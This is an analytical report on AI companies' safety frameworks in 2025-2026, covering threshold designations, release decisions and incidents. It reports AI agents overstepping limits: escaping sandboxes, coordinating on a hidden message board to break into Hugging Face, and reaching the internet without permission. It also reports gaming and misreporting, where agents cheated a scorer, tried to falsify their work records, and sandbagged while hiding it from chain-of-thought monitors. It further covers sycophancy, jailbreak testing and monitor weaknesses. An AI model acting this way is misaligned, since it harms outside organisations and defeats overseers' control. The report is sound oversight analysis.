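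Sixteen testers with PhDs relevant to biosafety then tried to break the safeguards. Of their 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. In each case, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that the content was allowed. The research group FAR.AI spent 40 hours on the system and found three partial weaknesses. It warned that the protections relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, so a failure in that monitoring could undermine the whole system. It still found the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested.

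The designation probably affected how OpenAI protected the agent, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the biological safeguards OpenAI had already been preparing for more than a year. As a rough comparison, on difficult prompts written by specialists, the agent's own training produced a safe answer 88% of the time, against 78% for o4-mini, which OpenAI had not designated High. OpenAI also disabled the agent's memory and limited its network access, but did so to protect users from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in a web page.

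*Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI's decision to designate the model High without definitive evidence, and held it up as an example for other developers. The decision was more cautious than waiting for proof, and it also allowed OpenAI to launch the product while it was still unclear whether the model had reached that level.

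### Gemini's alerts and a revised threshold

Google took the same approach with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August 2025. Google found that the model knew enough about some weapons scenarios to set off the early-warning alert, but that deciding whether it had reached the main threshold would take further study. Google released the model before settling that question, relying on an internal safety case that the new mitigations addressed the risk.

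In November, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) stated that later analysis had confirmed that Deep Think had not reached the threshold. By then, Google had rewritten the threshold. The August version covered models that could significantly assist a poorly resourced actor and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. The November version was based instead on additional expected harm at a severe scale, as Google's present threshold is. Google DeepMind (2025) presented the change as a way to focus the strictest measures on the most critical threats.

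Under the new version, Gemini 3 Pro did not even set off the alert. Yet it did notably better than Deep Think on a molecular cloning test, and its score on a virology test did not change significantly. The different verdict therefore seems to result more from the new definition than from any drop in ability.

The new definition may still be better, because expected harm is closer to what a threat model describes than a test score is. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro could save trained users time but gave people with less training minimal help, and sometimes made them worse off. Google DeepMind also kept its mitigations for biological and similar weapons as a precaution after the new verdict.

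In cybersecurity, Google's conclusion stayed the same while the scores rose sharply. Deep Think solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's main test, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. By then Google had introduced 13 harder ones, and Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish. Google again concluded that the model had reached the alert but not the threshold. Google had good reason to replace the first test, because a test that a model has nearly completed can no longer measure much, but the choice of replacement largely determined how far below the threshold the model appeared to be. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached a main threshold or any of the additional "tracked" levels it had introduced that April.

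### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

When a company decides that a model is below a threshold, the framework requires nothing more and the release usually goes ahead unchanged. These decisions get less attention than decisions that a model has crossed a threshold, but a mistake in one could be more serious because the model would be released without the safeguards it needs.

When Anthropic has judged that a model did not cross a threshold, the hardest judgments have been about AI R&D-4, which a model reaches when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The fear is that a model this capable could sabotage the research it was helping with if it had goals of its own. Under the policy in force until February 2026, if a model crossed this threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case", a document identifying the most immediate risks from the model and explaining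 how the company had reduced them.

Anthropic (2025) first wrote a document of this kind as a practice exercise for Claude Opus 4, and METR reviewed it. Anthropic had determined that Opus 4 was below the threshold, so it said that compliance with the policy did not depend on the report. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5 later in 2025, Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

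Claude Opus 4.6 was the first model covered by this promise. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold and published the report. Anthropic also acknowledged, as it had in both models' system cards, that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

This threshold compares a model with a junior colleague, so subjective judgement is hard to avoid. The researchers who use the model every day are well placed to make the comparison, and surveying them could reveal weaknesses that a coding test would miss. But they work for the company that wants to release the model, and outsiders cannot repeat the survey. The answers would also depend on how the question was worded. A researcher might think a model could do most of a junior colleague's tasks and still say it could not replace that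 person.

Anthropic handled uncertainty differently here than it had with biological weapons. It could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the biological weapons threshold, and treated the model as though it had. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out that the model had crossed this threshold, but still determined that it had not. Anthropic may have been more confident in its decision on Opus 4.6, since finding something hard to rule out is different from being unable to rule it out. A less generous reading is that a company finds it easier to be cautious when the safeguards are ready, as they were for Opus 4.

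The practical difference may have been small, because the sabotage report covered much of what an affirmative case would have covered. In this sense the threshold influenced Anthropic's work even though the company never declared that it had been crossed. But the report was a voluntary addition to a release that the policy already allowed. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy, and in April it clarified that the new AI research threshold refers to a doubling in the overall rate of AI progress, so doubling the productivity of individual researchers would not be enough.

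### Why the count could be misleading

Every entry in the table comes from the companies' own announcements. Each company wrote the threshold, chose most of the tests and decided what the results meant, although outside specialists helped with some of the testing. Errors are possible even when everyone acts in good faith. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become more likely to exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A crossing that nobody detected would appear in the record as an ordinary launch.

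The figure of zero stopped releases is especially uncertain because a company that abandons a model over a risk finding has no general duty to disclose that the model existed, and may have commercial reasons not to. Delays are nearly as hard to detect, because companies seldom announce release dates far in advance. When The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models* reported on Google's 2026 releases, the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro had still not appeared. There is no sign that a safety finding was responsible, but a delay caused by one would have looked the same from outside.

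Early preparation can also hide a threshold's effect on a release, as it likely did with OpenAI's work on cybersecurity. Between August and November 2025, the success rate of OpenAI's best model on a set of hacking challenges rose from 27% to 76%. That December, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it was planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold in cybersecurity. It described refusal training, monitoring across its products and a planned programme to give vetted security professionals greater access. OpenAI first designated a model High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

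The threshold was not the only reason for these preparations. OpenAI also wanted its models to give defenders an advantage over attackers, and was testing Aardvark, an AI system that finds and fixes security flaws, with a limited group of users. A programme for vetted professionals would serve the same aim, so OpenAI might have built some version of it without a High threshold.

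## What decided the handling of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each built a model that could find unknown security flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them. Anthropic had no threshold for this ability but still decided not to release its model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. OpenAI, which did have a threshold, announced on 7 August that GPT-6 Astra might have reached it, and began releasing the model 27 days later with new safeguards.

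### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, training had already shown signs of very strong general abilities, so the company first spent 24 hours checking the model for misalignment, which it had never done before an internal release. The check missed some problems. During a later test, researchers told an early version to escape from a secured computer. It did, and then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first put them to use.

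Hacking tests mattered most for the release. With little human guidance, Mythos Preview found zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and browsers, and often turned them into working attacks. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had exploited flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so very reliably in Anthropic's formal version of that exercise, which left out some of the browser's defences. Outside testers concluded that the model could carry out an entire attack on a small, weakly secured company network on its own. It failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial systems, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment).

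On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Instead, it offered access, for cybersecurity work only, to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws first. The programme was called Project Glasswing. Anthropic monitored these organisations' use of the model for misuse but did not block requests, because blocking them would have hampered the defenders too.

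Anthropic reasoned that attackers with access to Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws faster than they could without it, which amounts to a threat model. But the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy had no cyber threshold, so it did not require Anthropic to act on that threat model. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that the decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". If anything, its assessment under the policy supported an ordinary launch, because Anthropic found that catastrophic risks remained low and that the risk from new biological weapons would stay low even if anyone could use the model.

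It is unclear from the footnote whether another document played a part. Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework for meeting its legal obligations, under which a billion dollars in financial damage can count as catastrophic. A serious cyberattack could easily cause that much damage, but Anthropic does not give this as a reason for the decision.

Anthropic was aware of the danger when it wrote the policy. The commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the company's earlier view that cyber capabilities "require significant investigation". The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, called it alarming that the new version of the policy had not caught the problem, and "kind of wild" that Anthropic had left cyberattacks out when it already knew about Mythos. The dates partly support this complaint. Staff gained access to the model on the day the policy came out, but Anthropic has not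 said how much it knew by then about the model's hacking ability.

### A less confident verdict on AI research

The policy did apply to the question of whether Mythos Preview could dramatically speed up AI research. A positive answer could have triggered Anthropic's remaining promises to delay development. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the threshold, but held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model".

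Anthropic's automated tests no longer helped, because Mythos Preview beat the best human results on all of them. Anthropic therefore combined scores from hundreds of benchmarks into one index and compared the recent rate of improvement with the earlier rate. Progress had sped up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the recent period began. The threshold is roughly a doubling of the rate of progress caused by AI, so Anthropic also had to work out what had caused the acceleration.

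Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains came from human research done without significant help from AI. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public. It then considered how the new model might affect future research. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall rate of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that doubling the rate would take a productivity increase roughly ten times larger. thezvi objected that this sets the threshold at about a fortyfold increase and shows remarkably little concern about anything below it.

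Anthropic also surveyed 18 staff. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. The verdict rested mainly on the Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement that the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. The officer had talked to employees and watched how they worked.

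### The release of Claude Fable 5

The public waited nine weeks for a model of the same class. On 9 June, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported the launch of Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 does not answer certain questions about cybersecurity and biology, which Anthropic's chatbot passes to another model, Opus 4.8 (*Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). Anthropic also released Mythos 5, a version without some of these safeguards. According to *Behold Mythos!*, it went first to selected Glasswing partners.

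This followed the plan Anthropic set out in April, when it wrote that it was still developing safeguards for a general release. It intended to block clearly malicious requests, such as for computer worms, and most requests for help with exploits (working attacks on specific flaws). On the scale of decision outcomes, Mythos Preview counts as released with limits and Fable 5 as released with added safeguards. It is harder to say whether Anthropic delayed anything, because it had not announced an earlier public launch date.

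The policy did not require the April decision, but it may have made the June release easier. The cyber monitors on Mythos Preview use a technique similar to the one behind the biological weapons classifiers that Anthropic had developed to meet an earlier threshold.

### Astra from first finding to launch

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded it could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cyberattacks, meaning able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and testing.

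Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. The company had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release" while it strengthened its protections, which it now judged sufficient. Two days later, it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations. Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

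The strongest evidence for the designation came from two exercises described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. In one exercise, Astra spent 29 hours building a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then realised that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the other exercise, Astra took less than 12 hours to find several previously unknown flaws in a well-protected operating system and use one to gain more access than an ordinary user has.

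Benchmark scores contributed less to these decisions. Astra achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known browser flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspected that some of these flaws were in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data cutoff. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) during the test.

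Irregular, an outside security company, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have used these results to argue that Astra fell short of the Critical threshold, which refers to "many hardened" systems. It designated the model Critical anyway, which suggests that it did not choose the most convenient reading of its own definition.

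### What OpenAI added and what it restricted

OpenAI trained Astra to be more resistant to misuse. On a set of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky. Four outside companies found no serious jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria.

OpenAI also added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions while it uses tools, looks for actions the user did not authorise, and can pause or end a conversation. OpenAI had built a similar system for its own staff's use of Astra, encrypted the model's weights, and required the model to pass alignment tests before internal use. The external monitor runs alongside the model's work, so harm can occur before it steps in, and it cannot automatically pause some requests from developers.

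Access to Astra's hacking skills depends on who the user is. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that, at launch, users could review code for security flaws but not create exploits. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a demonstration exploit under ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a form of access for vetted defenders.

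These arrangements closely resemble Anthropic's. Both companies ended up selling a powerful model to the public with its most dangerous hacking skills blocked, while giving selected defenders fuller access.

### A model that is harder to monitor

Astra writes working notes, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's monitors depend partly on these notes, and its *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, disclosed that the notes had become less useful.

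The two main reasons are that Astra can do more without writing anything down and has more control over what it writes. The UK's AI Security Institute measured the length of maths problem each model could solve about half the time without written reasoning. It was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. OpenAI asked both models to follow arbitrary rules in their notes, such as using only lower-case letters. In notes of moderate length, Astra followed the rules 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%.

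This control could help a model hide what it is doing. OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to conceal that they were doing so. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberately wrong answers, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. Monitors that could also see the model's actions did much better in other tests, including one in which they caught every attack on a decoy system. They do not solve deliberate underperformance, because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model intended it. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably.

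That is a problem for any framework based on capability thresholds, because a company can place a model below a threshold only if it trusts the test results. OpenAI might not have noticed if Astra had hidden abilities in the tests that placed it below other thresholds, though this result does not show that it did, because OpenAI had to instruct it to underperform.

OpenAI answered that Astra was better aligned. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Outside testers had reservations. In the UK institute's simulated hacking challenges with apparent internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned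 being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence either way.

OpenAI's framework has no threshold for how easily people can monitor a model, so the decline did not trigger a requirement by itself. OpenAI promised not to accept further decline beyond a certain limit unless it found new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it did not say what the limit was.

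### Did OpenAI's framework cause the delay?

There is a good case that OpenAI's definition of the Critical level decided how it handled Astra. OpenAI had defined that level more than a year before it had results from the model. It announced its doubts before the safeguards were ready, which made a quick release awkward, and it made real sacrifices by pausing work and monitoring the model so widely. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of "plans to delay the release", which implies that it had planned to release Astra sooner.

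The main difficulty in attributing OpenAI's slowdown to the Astra finding is that the slowdown had already begun. The break-in at Hugging Face a few weeks earlier had led OpenAI to pause some training. In the same week as the finding, but before OpenAI announced it, a member of its technical staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

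According to OpenAI, it tightened its controls on training and testing after the break-in, and strengthened them further after it found that Astra might be Critical. The company's agents had acted without permission at Hugging Face, which readily explains the new monitoring for unauthorised actions. But it explains less well why OpenAI restricted exploit creation or set stricter limits for risky accounts. Those measures are aimed at malicious users, as in the threat model behind the Critical threshold. However, OpenAI had strengthened its protections against misuse with each launch since February, so Astra would probably have had some of them without a Critical designation.

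The framework therefore probably caused part of the delay and led to some of the safeguards. It could not have determined what those safeguards were, because its published text did not specify any for Critical models.

### Did the frameworks only record choices already made?

The timing in September somewhat supports this more sceptical view. Two days before the launch, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and, in the same announcement, declared its safeguards sufficient. It never publicly described Astra as Critical with inadequate safeguards, the situation in which its framework most clearly calls for a halt. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to move quickly. Axios noted that Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models that week.

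But the August announcement is hard to explain as a formality after the decision had already been made. OpenAI could have quietly strengthened its safeguards and launched Astra with a High designation. Instead, it drew attention to a danger it had not yet dealt with, although the label may also have helped advertise an unusually powerful product.

The charge fits one part of the Mythos case better. On 2 April, Anthropic reworded its AI research threshold, five days before publishing its verdict on whether the model met it. Staff had by then been using the model for more than five weeks, so the company had a fair idea of what it could do. Anthropic said that readers had found the old text unclear and that the substance had not changed significantly. That could well be true, but clarifying a threshold while judging a model against it invites suspicion. A separate post, *Anthropic did not publish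 a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, alleges that the company also published its analysis of the model's risks later than its policy required.

### How much depended on judgement?

The handling of Mythos Preview depended almost entirely on the judgment of Anthropic's leaders, who saw a danger that their policy did not cover and gave up, or at least postponed, the income from a general release. thezvi took some reassurance from this and argued that such decisions come down to trust, because a company that wants to do the sensible thing will do it without a rule, and rules will not protect the public from other companies. On the day the policy came out, an Anthropic employee wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company had always been able to revise its commitments, so they had never been as binding as some people thought.

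The Astra case suggests that this undervalues rules. OpenAI also relied on judgement, both when it decided that its safeguards were sufficient and when it decided that better alignment made up for weaker monitoring. But its framework required it to decide whether Astra met the definition of Critical, and outsiders can compare Irregular's results with that definition and dispute the designation. They could not check Anthropic's April decision in this way because there was no standard to compare it with. Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to everyone without breaking any cyber threshold in its policy.

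OpenAI's rules would probably have produced a similar outcome for Mythos Preview. If the model counted as High, as Anterola and colleagues judge, it would have needed misuse safeguards that Anthropic was still developing in April. But Anthropic's policy would not have required any response to Astra's ability to break into browsers and operating systems.

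## Did the threat models foresee the incidents, and what changed afterwards?

OpenAI slowed its research in August 2026 partly because of its doubts about Astra and partly because its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. (An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to carry out a long task largely on its own.) OpenAI and outside investigators have published detailed accounts of the break-in, so it is the best available test of whether threat models predict real incidents. The table compares it with three other incidents at OpenAI.

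| Incident | Had OpenAI written the danger down? | Was a matching protection working? | What changed within weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Yes, in its guidelines for model behaviour | No, OpenAI had no pre-release test for it | OpenAI withdrew the update and promised stricter release checks |
| Medicare portal breach, June 2026 | Only in general terms | No | No publicly known change |
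| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Partly | No, isolation failed and monitors did not cover the tests | Training pauses, wider monitoring, tighter isolation |
| Internet access during training, September 2026 | Yes, in a safety case | Not fully | A pause until 1 October, then offline training |

### How the break-in happened

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of several models with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must turn a given flaw in a program into a working attack and retrieve hidden data as proof. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had removed some of its usual safeguards to test the models' full abilities. It relied on isolation instead, giving the agents no direct internet access and no approved way to contact each other.

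The isolation failed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Other agents later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

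Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out the correct answers by cheating, but expected an automated scorer to reject any answer they had not reached in the intended way. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how the agents reached their answers, so the attack could not have improved their results.

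Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI learned this on 20 July and disclosed it the next day.

### What OpenAI had written beforehand

According to Cyber Daily, Hugging Face said the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting. That fairly describes what the agents could do, since OpenAI's framework already described models that find unknown flaws and attack well-protected systems without human help. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* had also listed hardened infrastructure, controls on outgoing network traffic and monitoring among the company's defences.

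But these documents mainly covered people misusing a model. Only OpenAI's staff, who wanted a test score, gave the agents instructions, and nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

This difference mattered because the protections in the framework depend on the threat. At the High level, which Sol had reached for cyberattacks, OpenAI requires misuse safeguards only before release, so the requirement never applies to a research model that nobody plans to release, however good it is at hacking. Such a model still needed security during development, but it was less clear what the framework required for a test meant to find out how dangerous a model was.

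OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework came closer. Dated 28 May 2026, it covers some internal models when the risk comes from "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Two days earlier, agents in a training run had reached the internet without permission. Nothing in OpenAI's accounts of the incident suggests that the framework affected how staff ran the July tests.

Outside specialists had also considered the risk. PulseAugur's *Internal AI agents posed small rogue deployment risks in early 2026* summarises METR's report for February and March on the agents that AI companies use internally. (A rogue deployment is a group of agents running without the company's knowledge or permission.) Yet the form of the July attack surprised even an expert who already knew it had happened. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) recalls starting work on METR's investigation thinking that a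 few agents had escaped separately. She had not expected hundreds of agents to cooperate, to risk failing their own tasks for the group, or to try to falsify the records of their work.

### The warnings before July

OpenAI could have prevented the break-in without foreseeing any of this, because its staff saw several signs of trouble first:

- In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board, and instances of forbidden internet access.
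- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Investigators found that someone had taken administrator control of it, so they rebuilt it and closed the gaps they knew about.
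- On 7 July, OpenAI restarted its cyber tests. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

The leaders who handled the July outage did not realise that the agents were coordinating. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. It has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

OpenAI also had automated monitors that checked a model's chain of thought for dangerous behaviour. The monitors concentrated on coding agents used by staff and on the most advanced training runs, which the company considered its riskiest work. On 18 August, OpenAI admitted that the monitors had not covered all the training and inference runs that used tools (inference means running a model rather than training it). The July tests were among the runs they missed.

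OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI had improved the monitors by studying the same incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June the responders had an alert, found the cause and let the test continue.

OpenAI could also have reduced the danger by running the models with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. In later experiments, models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure with these in place. OpenAI had left them out to measure what the models could do without protections, and it uses such measurements to decide which safeguards a release needs. The testing that the framework depends on was therefore itself a source of risk. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that models reached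 real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

### What OpenAI changed in July and August

OpenAI reacted quickly once it knew what had happened. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym and cut the network connections of its test environments. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. It also paused frontier models on its research computers wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided separately when each kind of work could resume. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement that the new controls came "at the cost of research velocity".

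OpenAI went further in its August announcement, saying it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, while staff ran smaller experiments to check the safeguards and the model's behaviour.

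Monitoring became compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. After the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that there is no real problem. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. That is less than 20% of all OpenAI's computing, but it is still a substantial ongoing use of computing power for a company that is usually short of it.

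OpenAI also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the framework dates mostly from 2023 and that the company was rewriting it because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. This suggests that Astra prompted the rewrite at least as much as the break-in did.

The dates help separate the two causes. The July shutdowns came before OpenAI's finding about Astra, so the finding cannot explain them. On 7 August, OpenAI extended monitoring from training and tests to every use of Astra with tools, and it explicitly based this step on the framework. OpenAI gives both reasons for the two-week pause and the delay to the largest run, and no public evidence shows what it would have done with only one.

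The causes may also have influenced each other. One of the models that broke into OpenAI's network on 19 July came from the same family as Astra, although OpenAI stresses that it was a distinct model with different later training. Staff who had just seen a related model take over part of their network had good reason to take Astra's test results seriously.

Earlier safety work also shaped the response. OpenAI could widen its monitoring within weeks because it had already built the monitors, and it says many of the alignment methods it adopted were in development well before the incident. A company starting from nothing in July would probably have had few safeguards ready by August. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee also reviewed the investigation and the repairs.

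### The September pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI model got onto the internet again. It was training on search tasks and was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models until 1 October.

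This time OpenAI had a safety case for the training. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company said the case depended on two assumptions, that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. The first assumption turned out to be false, so the case no longer justified continuing the training, whether or not the model had done any damage.

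In late May, staff saw forbidden internet access and work continued, but in September OpenAI paused its most advanced work after one agent visited a chatbot. A written assumption may explain the difference, because it gave staff a specific condition to check and a reason to stop when that condition was not met.

OpenAI might well have paused even without a safety case. The Hugging Face break-in had happened in between, so OpenAI knew what unauthorised internet access could lead to. Lawmakers and experts were also pressing it to slow down. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents, in which agents searching federal websites went beyond their instructions. The safeguards may also have had a second fault, since *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*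 (TechSpot, 2026) reported that a kill switch had failed.

### Safety cases and offline training

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. They would close much of the gap the July tests exposed, because they apply to a model in training even if nobody plans to release it.

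OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because AI models behave in unexpected ways at each new level of ability. The September incident supports that caution, since OpenAI's engineers had a reasonable argument but it depended on a network restriction that did not work.

In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described a more demanding way to check such assumptions. The company built an offline environment for training and evaluation, then had its strongest models attack it. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. OpenAI was deliberately looking for these failures, unlike the similar ones in the summer.

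On 18 November, OpenAI set out controls in *Managing frontier AI risk* that cover a model from research to use by staff and then to release, with a review before each move. Training takes place without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system stops the job automatically. Staff can also order a halt, which cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of the order. That limit doesn't include the time people need to notice a problem and decide what to do, which is where the response failed in June.

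### Two incidents with different outcomes

An earlier, much milder case shows the same weakness. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, a behaviour called sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

In a post the following month, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the formal tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the new version, so the company released it, which it later called the wrong decision.

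OpenAI's guidelines for its models already ruled out sycophancy, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The Preparedness Framework did not help either, because it deals with catastrophic harm. After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was testers' impressions rather than a score. As with the alert in June 2026, people had noticed the problem, but the decision-makers gave their observations too little weight.

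In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This case went differently because the government learned of the breach only in September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

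The breach came weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and involved a similar danger, an agent entering another organisation's system without permission. The breach led to no publicly known change in OpenAI's controls before July. By the time the Australian government found out about it, OpenAI had tightened those controls for other reasons.

### Do incidents change more than analysis does?

The Hugging Face case strongly supports this claim. OpenAI left its cyber tests unmonitored until agents had broken into another company, even though it had monitors that could have covered the tests and its framework treated cyberattacks as a serious risk. Within about a month of the break-in, it had made monitoring compulsory and accepted the cost. The incident also changed OpenAI's analysis. Its technical report now says organisations should stop assuming that a sophisticated cyberattack needs continuous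 human direction. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cited the break-in as a reason for stricter security standards across the industry.

But incidents do not automatically lead to change. OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission in May, set off an alarm in June and disabled an internal service in early July, and each time the company at most fixed the immediate problem. It made sweeping changes after a July attack that harmed another company, which had already announced the intrusion. Publicity and an outside victim may have mattered as much as the technical facts, although that attack was also much more serious than anything before it.

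The comparison is also biased in favour of incidents, because an analysis that prevents an accident leaves no dramatic event to cite as evidence. The Astra finding is a partial exception. Test results and a definition written in advance were enough to make OpenAI pause some of its work, even though Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack.

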